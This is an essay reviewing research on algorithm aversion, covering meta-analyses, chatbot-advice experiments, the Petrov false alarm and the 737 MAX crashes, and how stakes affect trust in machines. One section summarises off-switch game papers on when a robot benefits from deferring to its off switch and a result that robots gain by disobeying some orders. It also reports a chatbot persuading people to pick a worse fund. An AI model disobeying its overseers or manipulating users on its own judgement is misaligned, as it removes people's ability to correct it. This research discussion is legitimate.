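Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). The results varied widely. According to their full statistics, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, a new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. Reactions were least negative in business operations and most negative in transport.

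| Area | Number of effects | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Transport | 7 | −0.80 |

In transport and in legal and public safety, the two areas with the most negative averages, a machine's mistake could get someone killed or imprisoned. But a mistake can also kill in healthcare, where the average was close to that for business operations. The transport average comes from only seven effects and did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the business operations average. The areas also differ in many ways besides danger, such as how familiar people are with the machines.

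People's preferences clearly depended on which human the machine was compared with. The pooled effect was *d* = −0.27 when the human was an expert, which indicates a preference for the human, and 0.01 when the human was a non-expert, which indicates no preference. Four-fifths of the effects involved an expert, so the overall average depends heavily on which alternative researchers chose. This difference also helps reconcile Logg's results with Longoni's, since Logg's participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people and Longoni's compared one with medical professionals. Choosing a qualified doctor over a machine is hardly irrational for someone who knows nothing about the machine's record.

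Most of the experiments gave no such record. Only 35 of the 440 effects came from experiments in which the machine was better than the human, and their average *d* was −0.11, which is not clearly different from zero. If people cared only about performance, the average should be well above zero, so this is some evidence that being a machine counts against a provider. It does not show that most people rejected the better machine, since some of these effects may reflect only a weaker preference for a better machine than for an equally good human, as in Longoni's experiments.

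The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest for robots (*d* = −0.83), while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 robot effects, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about self-driving vehicles or other machines that act in the physical world.

### Is aversion fading?

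Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had weakened over time. The average was −0.42 for research published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for research published from 2020 onwards. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, says the decline has been especially marked since tools such as ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But the research in the meta-analysis ends in 2023, so few of the experiments could have used those tools. Researchers may also have changed the tasks and machines they studied, which would move the average even if attitudes had stayed the same.

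The researchers also report that aversion shrinks in more realistic experiments, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. Effects were somewhat less negative when participants' rewards depended on their choices (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23). They were slightly more negative in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when participants saw something richer than plain text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 21 of the effects came from field settings.

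### What people say and what they do

People's attitudes to a machine are an uncertain guide to whether they will reject it in a dangerous moment. A driver may override an automatic braking system they have praised, or leave on one they dislike. The meta-analyses differ on how closely behaviour follows attitudes. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of machines in attitudes than in behaviour, while Zehnle's data showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

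A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), found almost no gap between attitudes and behaviour. It combined 287 effects and found an average *d* of −0.15. The average was −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the paper counted intentions to use a machine as behaviour, and only seven of its effects came from real-world settings. The finding mainly shows that people in experiments give similar answers when asked whether they like a machine and whether they would use it.

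In Zehnle's data on research from 2020 onwards, people rated machines' competence and performance about the same as humans' (0.02), but their behaviour still favoured the human (−0.19). Similarly, some participants in 2015 thought the model was more accurate but still bet on the human. Believing that machines are competent may not be enough to make people use them.

People also accepted machines that advised more readily than machines that acted. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance when AI carried out a task itself, after allowing for many other differences between studies. In Zehnle's data, *d* was −0.28 for machines with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for those with limited autonomy. A system that brakes or steers by itself may therefore meet more resistance than one that only sounds a warning, even if both detect danger equally well.

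### Tests with current chatbots

Several more recent experiments with conversational AI have found little or no aversion. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions across 25 academic subjects. They gave advice similar weight whether they were told it came from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". They also gave similar weight to correct and incorrect advice, so their lack of aversion did not mean they could tell when the chatbot was right.

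Later work on the effect of labels also supports this view. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour those written by humans. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether identical advice was labelled as human or AI.

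*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports experiments in which people could talk with an adviser before choosing between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told that a bank with an interest in the outcome had provided it. These people were not averse to machine advice, and many chose the worse fund because they relied on it too much.

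People can prefer an AI's advice and still not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. Since there was no correct amount to give, the experiment cannot show whether people would follow a machine that was right.

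PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an online experiment with 1,502 US adults in which participants trusted health advice from a human nurse more than advice from AI. They trusted a system described as a specialised health AI no more than ChatGPT. But how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than who gave it. Landrum, one of the researchers, suggests that when good medical advice is surprising and the stakes are high, an AI system may need to explain why its recommendation makes sense.

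## The view that keeping one's own judgement is often reasonable

People can have good reasons to want the final decision, even when a machine has a better record. A person may have information about the case that the machine lacks, or have reason to think its record does not apply. They may want protection against a rare disaster, or believe that a human should be accountable for the decision. Someone can act on these reasons without disliking machines or misjudging their accuracy.

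### Knowing something the machine does not

In Meehl's standard example of private information, someone who knows that a professor is in a hip cast can rightly reject a formula's prediction that he will go to the cinema. But Grove and Meehl warned that experts think they have found such "broken legs" far too often. Arithmetic with odds shows how strong a new fact has to be to justify overruling the formula.

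The formula gave the professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema, which is the same as odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. A fact that the formula left out changes the odds like this:

new odds = formula's odds × (share of cinema-goers with the fact ÷ share of stay-at-homes with the fact)

If hip casts are 500 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go to the cinema, the odds of a cinema trip fall to about 1 to 95, a chance of about 1 per cent.

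Suppose that a formula gives a prisoner a 70 per cent chance of reoffending, but his remorse impresses the parole board. If 60 per cent of prisoners who go straight show remorse like his, and so do 40 per cent of those who reoffend, his chance of reoffending falls only to 61 per cent. For it to fall below 50 per cent, remorse would have to be more than 2.3 times as common among prisoners who go straight as among those who reoffend. Even the drop to 61 per cent is too large if the formula already includes facts that tend to go with remorse, such as completing a treatment programme. A board that knows none of these figures cannot tell whether the prisoner's remorse is a good enough reason to overrule the formula.

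People sometimes object that a formula describes groups, while they are judging an individual. In his 1954 book, Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Allport was right that knowing more about the boy could change the estimate. But until somebody learns something specific about him, the group's figure is the best guide, because being an individual does not make his risk higher or lower. Similarly, patients who worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them have a good reason to reject its advice only if they can name something unusual that affects the diagnosis.

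People's knowledge of their own values is a kind of private information that is much harder to dispute. A formula may correctly predict that an operation would give a singer two more years to live, but it can't determine whether those years are worth losing her voice. She can refuse the operation without claiming to predict survival better than the formula, because she is relying on her knowledge of what she values, and she is usually the better judge of that.

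### When a good record does not cover the case

A machine's record comes from past cases, and something may have gone wrong in the present one. The best-known example is a Soviet false alarm in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning bunker near Moscow, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Petrov nevertheless decided that the warning was false and did not report an attack.

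He had better reasons than a general distrust of computers. His main one, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite technology. The more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, although it could have detected incoming missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out these reflections.

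Petrov's doubts also make sense statistically, because even a very accurate alarm is often wrong when the danger is rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 10,000. If an attack comes on one day in 100,000, a million days will produce roughly 10 real warnings and 100 false ones, so a given warning has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. During a crisis in which the daily risk is one in 1,000, a warning from the same system, with the same error rates, has a 91 per cent chance of being real. An officer therefore needs to know how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and in September 1983 the political tension was a reason to take the warning more seriously.

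People remember Petrov because he was right, but an officer could have used much of the same reasoning to dismiss a real but small attack, at least until the radar picked up the missiles. There were other false alarms, including one in 1960 when an American radar registered the rising moon as a Soviet missile, though Russia Matters notes that people still debate how close each incident came to disaster. Such cases show that overriding a machine can prevent a catastrophe, but not how often it would cause one.

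Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when a person is right but cannot override the machine. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading that was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

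MCAS worked as programmed, but with false information. A long record of correct operation with working sensors would have been no evidence that it was right on those flights. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to adjust the tail, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots in their manuals that MCAS existed.

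In both stories, the system was wrong and people had evidence from outside it. Petrov had the ground radar, and the Lion Air pilots had a second set of instruments that disagreed with the first. Such evidence is a much better reason to override a machine than knowing that machines sometimes fail, because even an accurate machine sometimes fails and those failures are already included in its record.

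### Review as insurance

Having a person check a machine's decisions can make sense even when the person has no private information and sees no sign of a fault. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful if the machine's worst mistakes are very harmful and the reviewer can stop them.

Suppose that a machine proposes an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 100. If it acts without review, the average result is

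0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

Now add a reviewer who judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad, and who can block it at no cost. The reviewer approves 80 per cent of the good actions and mistakenly approves 20 per cent of the bad ones, so the average result is

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 5.2.

Review loses 1.8 on average by blocking some good actions, but it reduces the expected loss from bad actions from 10 to 2. If a bad action loses only 20, review still loses 1.8 by blocking good actions, but it reduces the expected loss from bad ones only from 2 to 0.4. That saves 1.6, which is less than the 1.8 lost, so review is not worthwhile.

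| Loss from a bad action | Act without review | Act only if the reviewer approves | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 400 | −31 | −0.8 | 0 |

With these probabilities, review is better than acting unchecked if a bad action loses more than 22.5. Above 360, the reviewer's occasional mistakes lose so much that it is best not to act. This supports, up to a point, the common feeling that people should keep more control as the stakes rise. A reviewer's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Someone who approved everything would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than the reviewer in the example, but would never stop a bad action, so the average result would be −1 again.

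In computer science, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of this problem. It models a robot designed to do whatever is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

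A perfectly rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore never does worse than the robot's other options, and it does better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

- the expected gain from good actions, which the person lets through
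- the expected loss from bad actions, which the person stops

In the example with a loss of 100, these amounts are 9 and 10, so a perfect reviewer would add 9. With a loss of 20, they are 9 and 2, so the reviewer would add only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, but their calculation also gives the off switch's value to the person, because the robot's aim is to benefit that person.

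The switch is useful only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If they press it at random, the robot gains nothing by waiting for them instead of choosing the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would be very unlikely to recognise a fault or respond to it properly, so the car should not offer them an off switch.

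To represent people who make mistakes, they assumed that errors become rarer as more depends on the decision. The probability that the person allows an action is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where a higher *β* means a less reliable person. This assumption is generous to human reviewers. If *β* is set so that the person approves an action worth 10 with probability 0.8, the person would approve an action worth −100 only about once in a million times. The earlier example assumed one time in five. In real life, a disastrous action may look just like a good one until it is too late, as a false missile warning can look like a real one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this pattern of human error, and the bell-shaped beliefs that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot, typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

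Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reply in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that always giving people their way can also leave them worse off. They modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. An obedient robot follows every order, so it can never do better than the person. Another robot treats each order as evidence of what the person really wants, then does whatever seems best given all the orders so far. Milli and colleagues proved that, if its model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

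All of the gain comes from the orders that the robot disobeys. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, a robot that estimated the person's wishes obeyed most orders at first. As it learned more, it disobeyed more often, until it followed only the orders that were best. The less rational the person was, the more disobedience could gain, but the longer the robot took to learn what the person wanted.

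These results depend on the robot's model including everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the relevant features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, it obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the obedient robot. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to do what the person asked. A sound model should nearly always pass this check, so if it often failed, the robot treated its model as incomplete and kept obeying. With the safeguard, a robot whose model lacked some features performed better, and one whose model had them all did as well as before.

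A person may know something that a machine does not because its designers left out a relevant feature. Someone who takes the wheel because a self-driving car is going too fast in the snow may have noticed such a feature, but a child who switches to manual driving by accident has not. Milli and colleagues give both examples and conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

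Both papers use mathematical models, so they can show when a veto would be valuable but not how well people use one. The off-switch model also assumes that stopping is safe. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until a clerk has looked at it, but a pilot cannot pause an aircraft that is about to hit another. In an emergency, rejecting the machine's action means choosing a different one, which may be just as dangerous.

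### Someone who answers for the decision

Some people would want a human to make certain decisions even if a machine were more accurate and all its equipment was working. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray tested this attitude through a series of online experiments with people in the United States and Canada. Most participants read about either a human or a machine making a decision about life or liberty, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide.

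| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants found the machine less acceptable even when the surgery was a complete success, so their objection was not based only on expecting a worse result. Bigman and Gray attribute the difference partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Participants who saw more of these abilities in a decision-maker tended to find it more acceptable. But when the researchers gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people did not find it significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that the emotional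 machine may have unsettled people, cancelling out any benefit.

A further experiment tested how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. Participants chose whether a doctor or a computer should make the decision about the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95 per cent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 per cent chose it, so most people gave up their preference for a human once the computer was clearly more accurate. The other 28 per cent showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they chose the doctor knowing that the computer was better. Their choice would lead to about 20 more failures in every 100 such decisions.

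The computer's advantage had much less influence when participants could not compare the two directly. In another version, each person read that doctors averaged a 75 per cent success rate, then rated either a doctor or a computer with a rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The higher rate made no significant difference to how acceptable participants found either one. This counts against treating the ratings as considered moral judgements, because such a judgement about a child's life should presumably take account of the child's chances.

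These experiments measured who people think should decide, not who they think should answer for the result. They show that many people want a human in charge, but that does not make the preference right. Other evidence suggests that the preference sometimes rests on a factual mistake. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants predictions about whether loan applicants would repay, and attributed them to either a statistical model or a human analyst. The predictions were identical, but participants rated the model's as less fair and harder to interpret. They judged a model that was biased against women especially harshly, and rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased model.

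Mok and colleagues think people care about how someone reaches a decision as well as about the result, and it is reasonable to care about the process. An applicant can ask an analyst to explain a refusal and can argue with the explanation. But participants also wrongly rated the model's predictions as less accurate than the analyst's.

Pope Leo XIV made the argument from responsibility more directly in a Vatican address in October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. He argued that people must never delegate certain decisions to machines, and gave the example of someone who risks becoming a mere piece of data when their name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight"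 (English version quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also opposed giving machines legal personhood, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing a "faceless entity".

This argument applies even when the machine is accurate. If a drone kills a family by mistake, the survivors may want someone to explain the decision, admit fault and put things right, and a low error rate gives them none of that. Leo called for institutions that could examine decisions about AI, allow people to challenge them and provide remedies. He also urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. Silverman reports that the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had made a similar appeal in August, warning that the world was close to allowing "the autonomous targeting of humans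 by machines".

The reply is that the people affected also have a claim to the more accurate decision. Knowing whom to blame does not restore the freedom of a defendant who was jailed because a judge overrode a correct prediction. Dawes made a similar point about admissions committees, which rarely see the people whom their exceptions harm. Likewise, if a machine would hit fewer civilians than a human operator, insisting on a human operator would mean more civilian deaths. This argument requires evidence that the machine is more accurate in actual combat, where conditions may differ greatly from those of a test.

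Whether the preference is reasonable also depends on who chooses and who bears the risk. A patient who wants a doctor to decide, knowing that a computer is more accurate, risks her own health, but a hospital that makes the same choice for all its patients risks their health and needs a better reason than unease. A doctor who overrides the computer because she fears blame is protecting herself rather than taking responsibility for the patient.

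The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a person can take responsibility for a decision without relying on their own prediction. A doctor who follows a computer's recommendation can check that it applies to the patient, explain why she followed it and accept the consequences. She is as responsible for that decision as for one she made alone, so her responsibility is a reason to let her decide, but not a reason for her to reject good advice. In another of Bigman and Gray's experiments, 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor to decide about the child's surgery with a computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

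## Does greater danger strengthen the preference?

People who want a human to answer for a decision presumably want one more strongly when a mistake could kill or imprison someone. If so, they would reject better machines most often where doing so causes the most harm. Filiz, Judek and colleagues found this pattern in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023) and called it the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". Other researchers have found that higher stakes have a weaker effect, no effect, or the opposite effect.

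### Serious and trivial services

Filiz and colleagues asked 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany to each imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student rated how serious the service was from 0 to 10 and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it. The algorithm would succeed 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. Students earned €4 if their service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service.

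| Services (average rating) | Average for the group | Chose the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans (9.4), driving (8.9), assessing criminal case files (8.7) | 9.0 | 35 of 71 (49.3%) |
| Choosing recipes (7.9), matchmaking (6.3), forecasting the weather (5.5) | 6.5 | 21 of 72 (29.2%) |

The students knew that the algorithm was better, so those who chose the experts showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so pay more attention to the algorithm's better odds. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014): chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 14 of 1,000 such experiments. But the groups were small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points.

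The services also differed in many ways besides seriousness. People may distrust self-driving cars because the technology is new, and trust computers with the weather because forecasters have long used them. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also differed in complexity, subjectivity and moral weight. *When it really matters* (2024), a working paper on their follow-up experiment, accepts the criticism that a general dislike of self-driving cars or dating sites may have driven the result. A dislike of computer matchmaking would have made the result weaker, though, because matchmaking was one of the less serious services.

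Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. One division separated everyday tasks from unfamiliar ones. Only the division by seriousness produced a significant difference, although the division by how established the technology was came close (p = 0.056). This test cannot separate the explanations well, because swapping one service from each group turns any division into any other. Only about 24 students saw each service, so a few people's choices could determine which division looks best.

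In another analysis, the researchers ignored the type of service and used only the students' ratings of seriousness. For each extra point, the share who chose the algorithm was 3.9 percentage points lower. They argue that this result holds regardless of the scenario. But the ratings depended partly on which service a student saw, so the analysis does not remove the effects of other differences between the services.

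### Changing only the consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of a wrong decision. They asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. An experienced management consultant handled such decisions successfully in 60 of 100 cases, and a specialised computer program did so in 70. Half the students read that a wrong decision would slightly reduce the company's turnover and profit, while the other half read that it would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's survival.

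| Chose the consultant | Minor consequences | Serious consequences | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 students | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) | 0.056 |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) | 0.008 |
| 51 other students (by subtraction) | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) | 0.46 |

The overall difference is just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result for business students is much stronger, and Filiz and colleagues rely on it to conclude that serious consequences increase aversion. They suggest that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision. But their hypothesis was about all the students, and the other 51 chose the consultant slightly less often when the consequences were serious. Chance can easily make an effect look large in one subgroup and absent in another, so the figure for all 150 students is more reliable.

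That is a rise of 13 percentage points, with a plausible range from zero to 27. Even if the true difference is 13 points, an experiment this small would find it statistically significant only about half the time. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group, instead of 75, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

In both experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was another expert, not the participant's own judgement. The stakes were also imaginary, since students earned the same amount for a success (€4 in the first experiment and €1 in the second) however much depended on the decision in the story. Filiz and colleagues explain that different rewards would have made no sense to students who saw only one version. But a manager who might really lose the company could study the odds more carefully, or worry more about having to justify trusting a computer.

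Even if these estimates are right, aversion does more harm as the stakes rise mainly because each failure does more damage. Choosing the human expert lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so a rise from 17.3 to 30.7 per cent in the share choosing the expert adds about 1.3 failures per 100 decisions, and a rise from 29.2 to 49.3 per cent adds about 2. A missed tumour is far worse than a bland dinner, so rejecting a better algorithm would do more harm in serious decisions even if people rejected it equally often in trivial ones.

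### Experiments that found no effect or the opposite

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, also varied the consequences within the same story. They analysed the answers of 709 people who read that either a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned John down for a job or a mortgage, with mild or severe consequences for him. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the mistake as less acceptable when an algorithm had made it (2.59 against 2.81), and they were keener to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44).

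Participants were more upset when the consequences were severe, but severity did not significantly change the gap between their reactions to the human and to the algorithm on eight of the nine measures. On the ninth, whether the decision-maker needed improvement, severity made participants somewhat less keen to have the human trained, but they were just as keen to have the algorithm improved.

This study was much larger than the 2026 experiment, so it would probably have revealed a strong effect of severity on the gap. But Renier's participants were reacting to a mistake that had already happened, while Filiz's were choosing an adviser in advance. People may be no harsher on a machine after a serious mistake than after a minor one, and still hesitate to trust it with a serious decision. Losing a mortgage is also much less serious than losing a life.

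Saragih and Morrison found the reverse of Filiz's result. They asked 218 people to choose between an algorithm's advice and a human expert's in imaginary situations, ranging from choosing films and restaurants to medical treatment and evacuation from a bush fire. The algorithm's record was as good as the expert's, better, or far better. People were more willing to take the algorithm's advice on decisions they considered more significant, and this difference was clearest when its record was far better. As in the 2023 experiment, a weakness is that the scenarios differed in more than their stakes.

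The size of the machine's advantage may explain part of the disagreement. In Filiz's serious scenarios, the algorithms were 10 percentage points better than the experts, and 49 per cent of people chose the experts. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, the computer was 20 points better than the doctor, and 28 per cent chose the doctor. The experiments differ too much for a firm comparison, but it would make sense for people to give a large difference in success rates more weight when a life depends on it.

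### When the alternative is one's own answer

Two more recent studies raised the stakes for people choosing between a machine's answer and their own. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. Others read that it was life-threatening and that they would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent.

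Johnson expected people with more at stake to examine the AI's advice more critically. They spent longer on each case, but they accepted more wrong advice and were no more accurate. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42 per cent of the time at low stakes and 33 per cent at high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The two groups trusted the AI about equally.

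Johnson suggests that people who cannot check their own judgement may defer to a machine under pressure, perhaps because doing so spreads the responsibility. That would be the opposite of the usual argument about responsibility, since people would be following the machine to avoid blame. However, the study was small, and both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the story about a deadly disease may not have made the task feel much more serious.

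Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a change in the other direction. They asked people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some participants could consult an AI, whose answers were nearly always wrong. Some also gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

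The money made people less likely to consult the AI. In an experiment with 812 people, those with access to the AI consulted it on 91 per cent of the questions when no money was at stake and on 82 per cent when money was. In another, with 843 people, the figures were 88 and 76 per cent. In a further experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among people who saw the advice, the money raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent, so they evidently rejected the advice more often.

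These stakes were real but tiny, and involved no danger. Marcoccia and colleagues mainly studied how often people would admit that they did not know, so the finding about consulting the AI needs a separate test. Nobody had told the participants that the AI was the better judge, and relying on it less served them well. None of them received advice from a human, so the money may have made them warier of advice in general.

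The evidence that higher stakes strengthen the preference therefore comes mainly from Filiz's two experiments, and only the later one isolates the effect of the consequences. In that experiment, serious consequences increased the preference for a human expert over a better machine by 13 percentage points. This is the best available estimate, but the true effect could be zero, and 69 per cent of the students chose the program even when the company's survival was in question. The evidence is even weaker when people choose between the machine and their own answer, because higher stakes increased reliance on the machine in Johnson's study but reduced it in Marcoccia's. Differences between fields don't settle the question either, since Zehnle's meta-analysis found strong aversion in transport but little in healthcare.

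### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Self-driving cars put people in real danger, and researchers can compare the cars' crash record with that of human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied how safe the cars would have to be before people would ride in them. They analysed answers from 1,745 Americans, following a plan registered in advance. Half the respondents considered a self-driving taxi, and the other half a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had measured. Both groups gave the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents).

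Only 11 per cent of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They were not significantly more willing to accept a human driver at that level, so a dislike of machines does not explain the low figure. At higher levels of safety, they did prefer the human. Among people who thought that everyone driving like them would prevent less than 90 per cent of accidents, the odds of accepting a driver 90 per cent safer than average were about twice as high for a human as for a machine.

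The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they were safer than the car were also much less likely to accept it. Some may have been right, because drunk and reckless drivers raise the average accident rate, and a careful driver could easily be more than 10 per cent safer than that average. But so many people are unlikely to be that much safer, and respondents could not rate themselves as worse than average on the scale.

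In a second survey, of 896 people, Shariff and colleagues used a scale that did allow this. Respondents ranked themselves against other drivers, and said how highly a car or a human driver would have to rank before they would accept a ride. Respondents who ranked themselves below the 90th percentile for safety clearly preferred a human driver at that level to an equally safe machine. Those who ranked themselves above it showed much less preference for the human, which suggests many of them thought neither drove as well as they did.

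Neither survey varied the danger, since a crash is just as serious in a taxi with a driver as in one without. The results therefore can't show that danger strengthens the preference for humans, but they do show that people also demand a great deal of human drivers when their own safety is at risk. Demanding so much could lead to many deaths if it delays self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation report, which estimated that introducing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were almost perfect.

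### The record of cars without drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-documented crash record. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation, published a comparison of crashes per mile. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The results may differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

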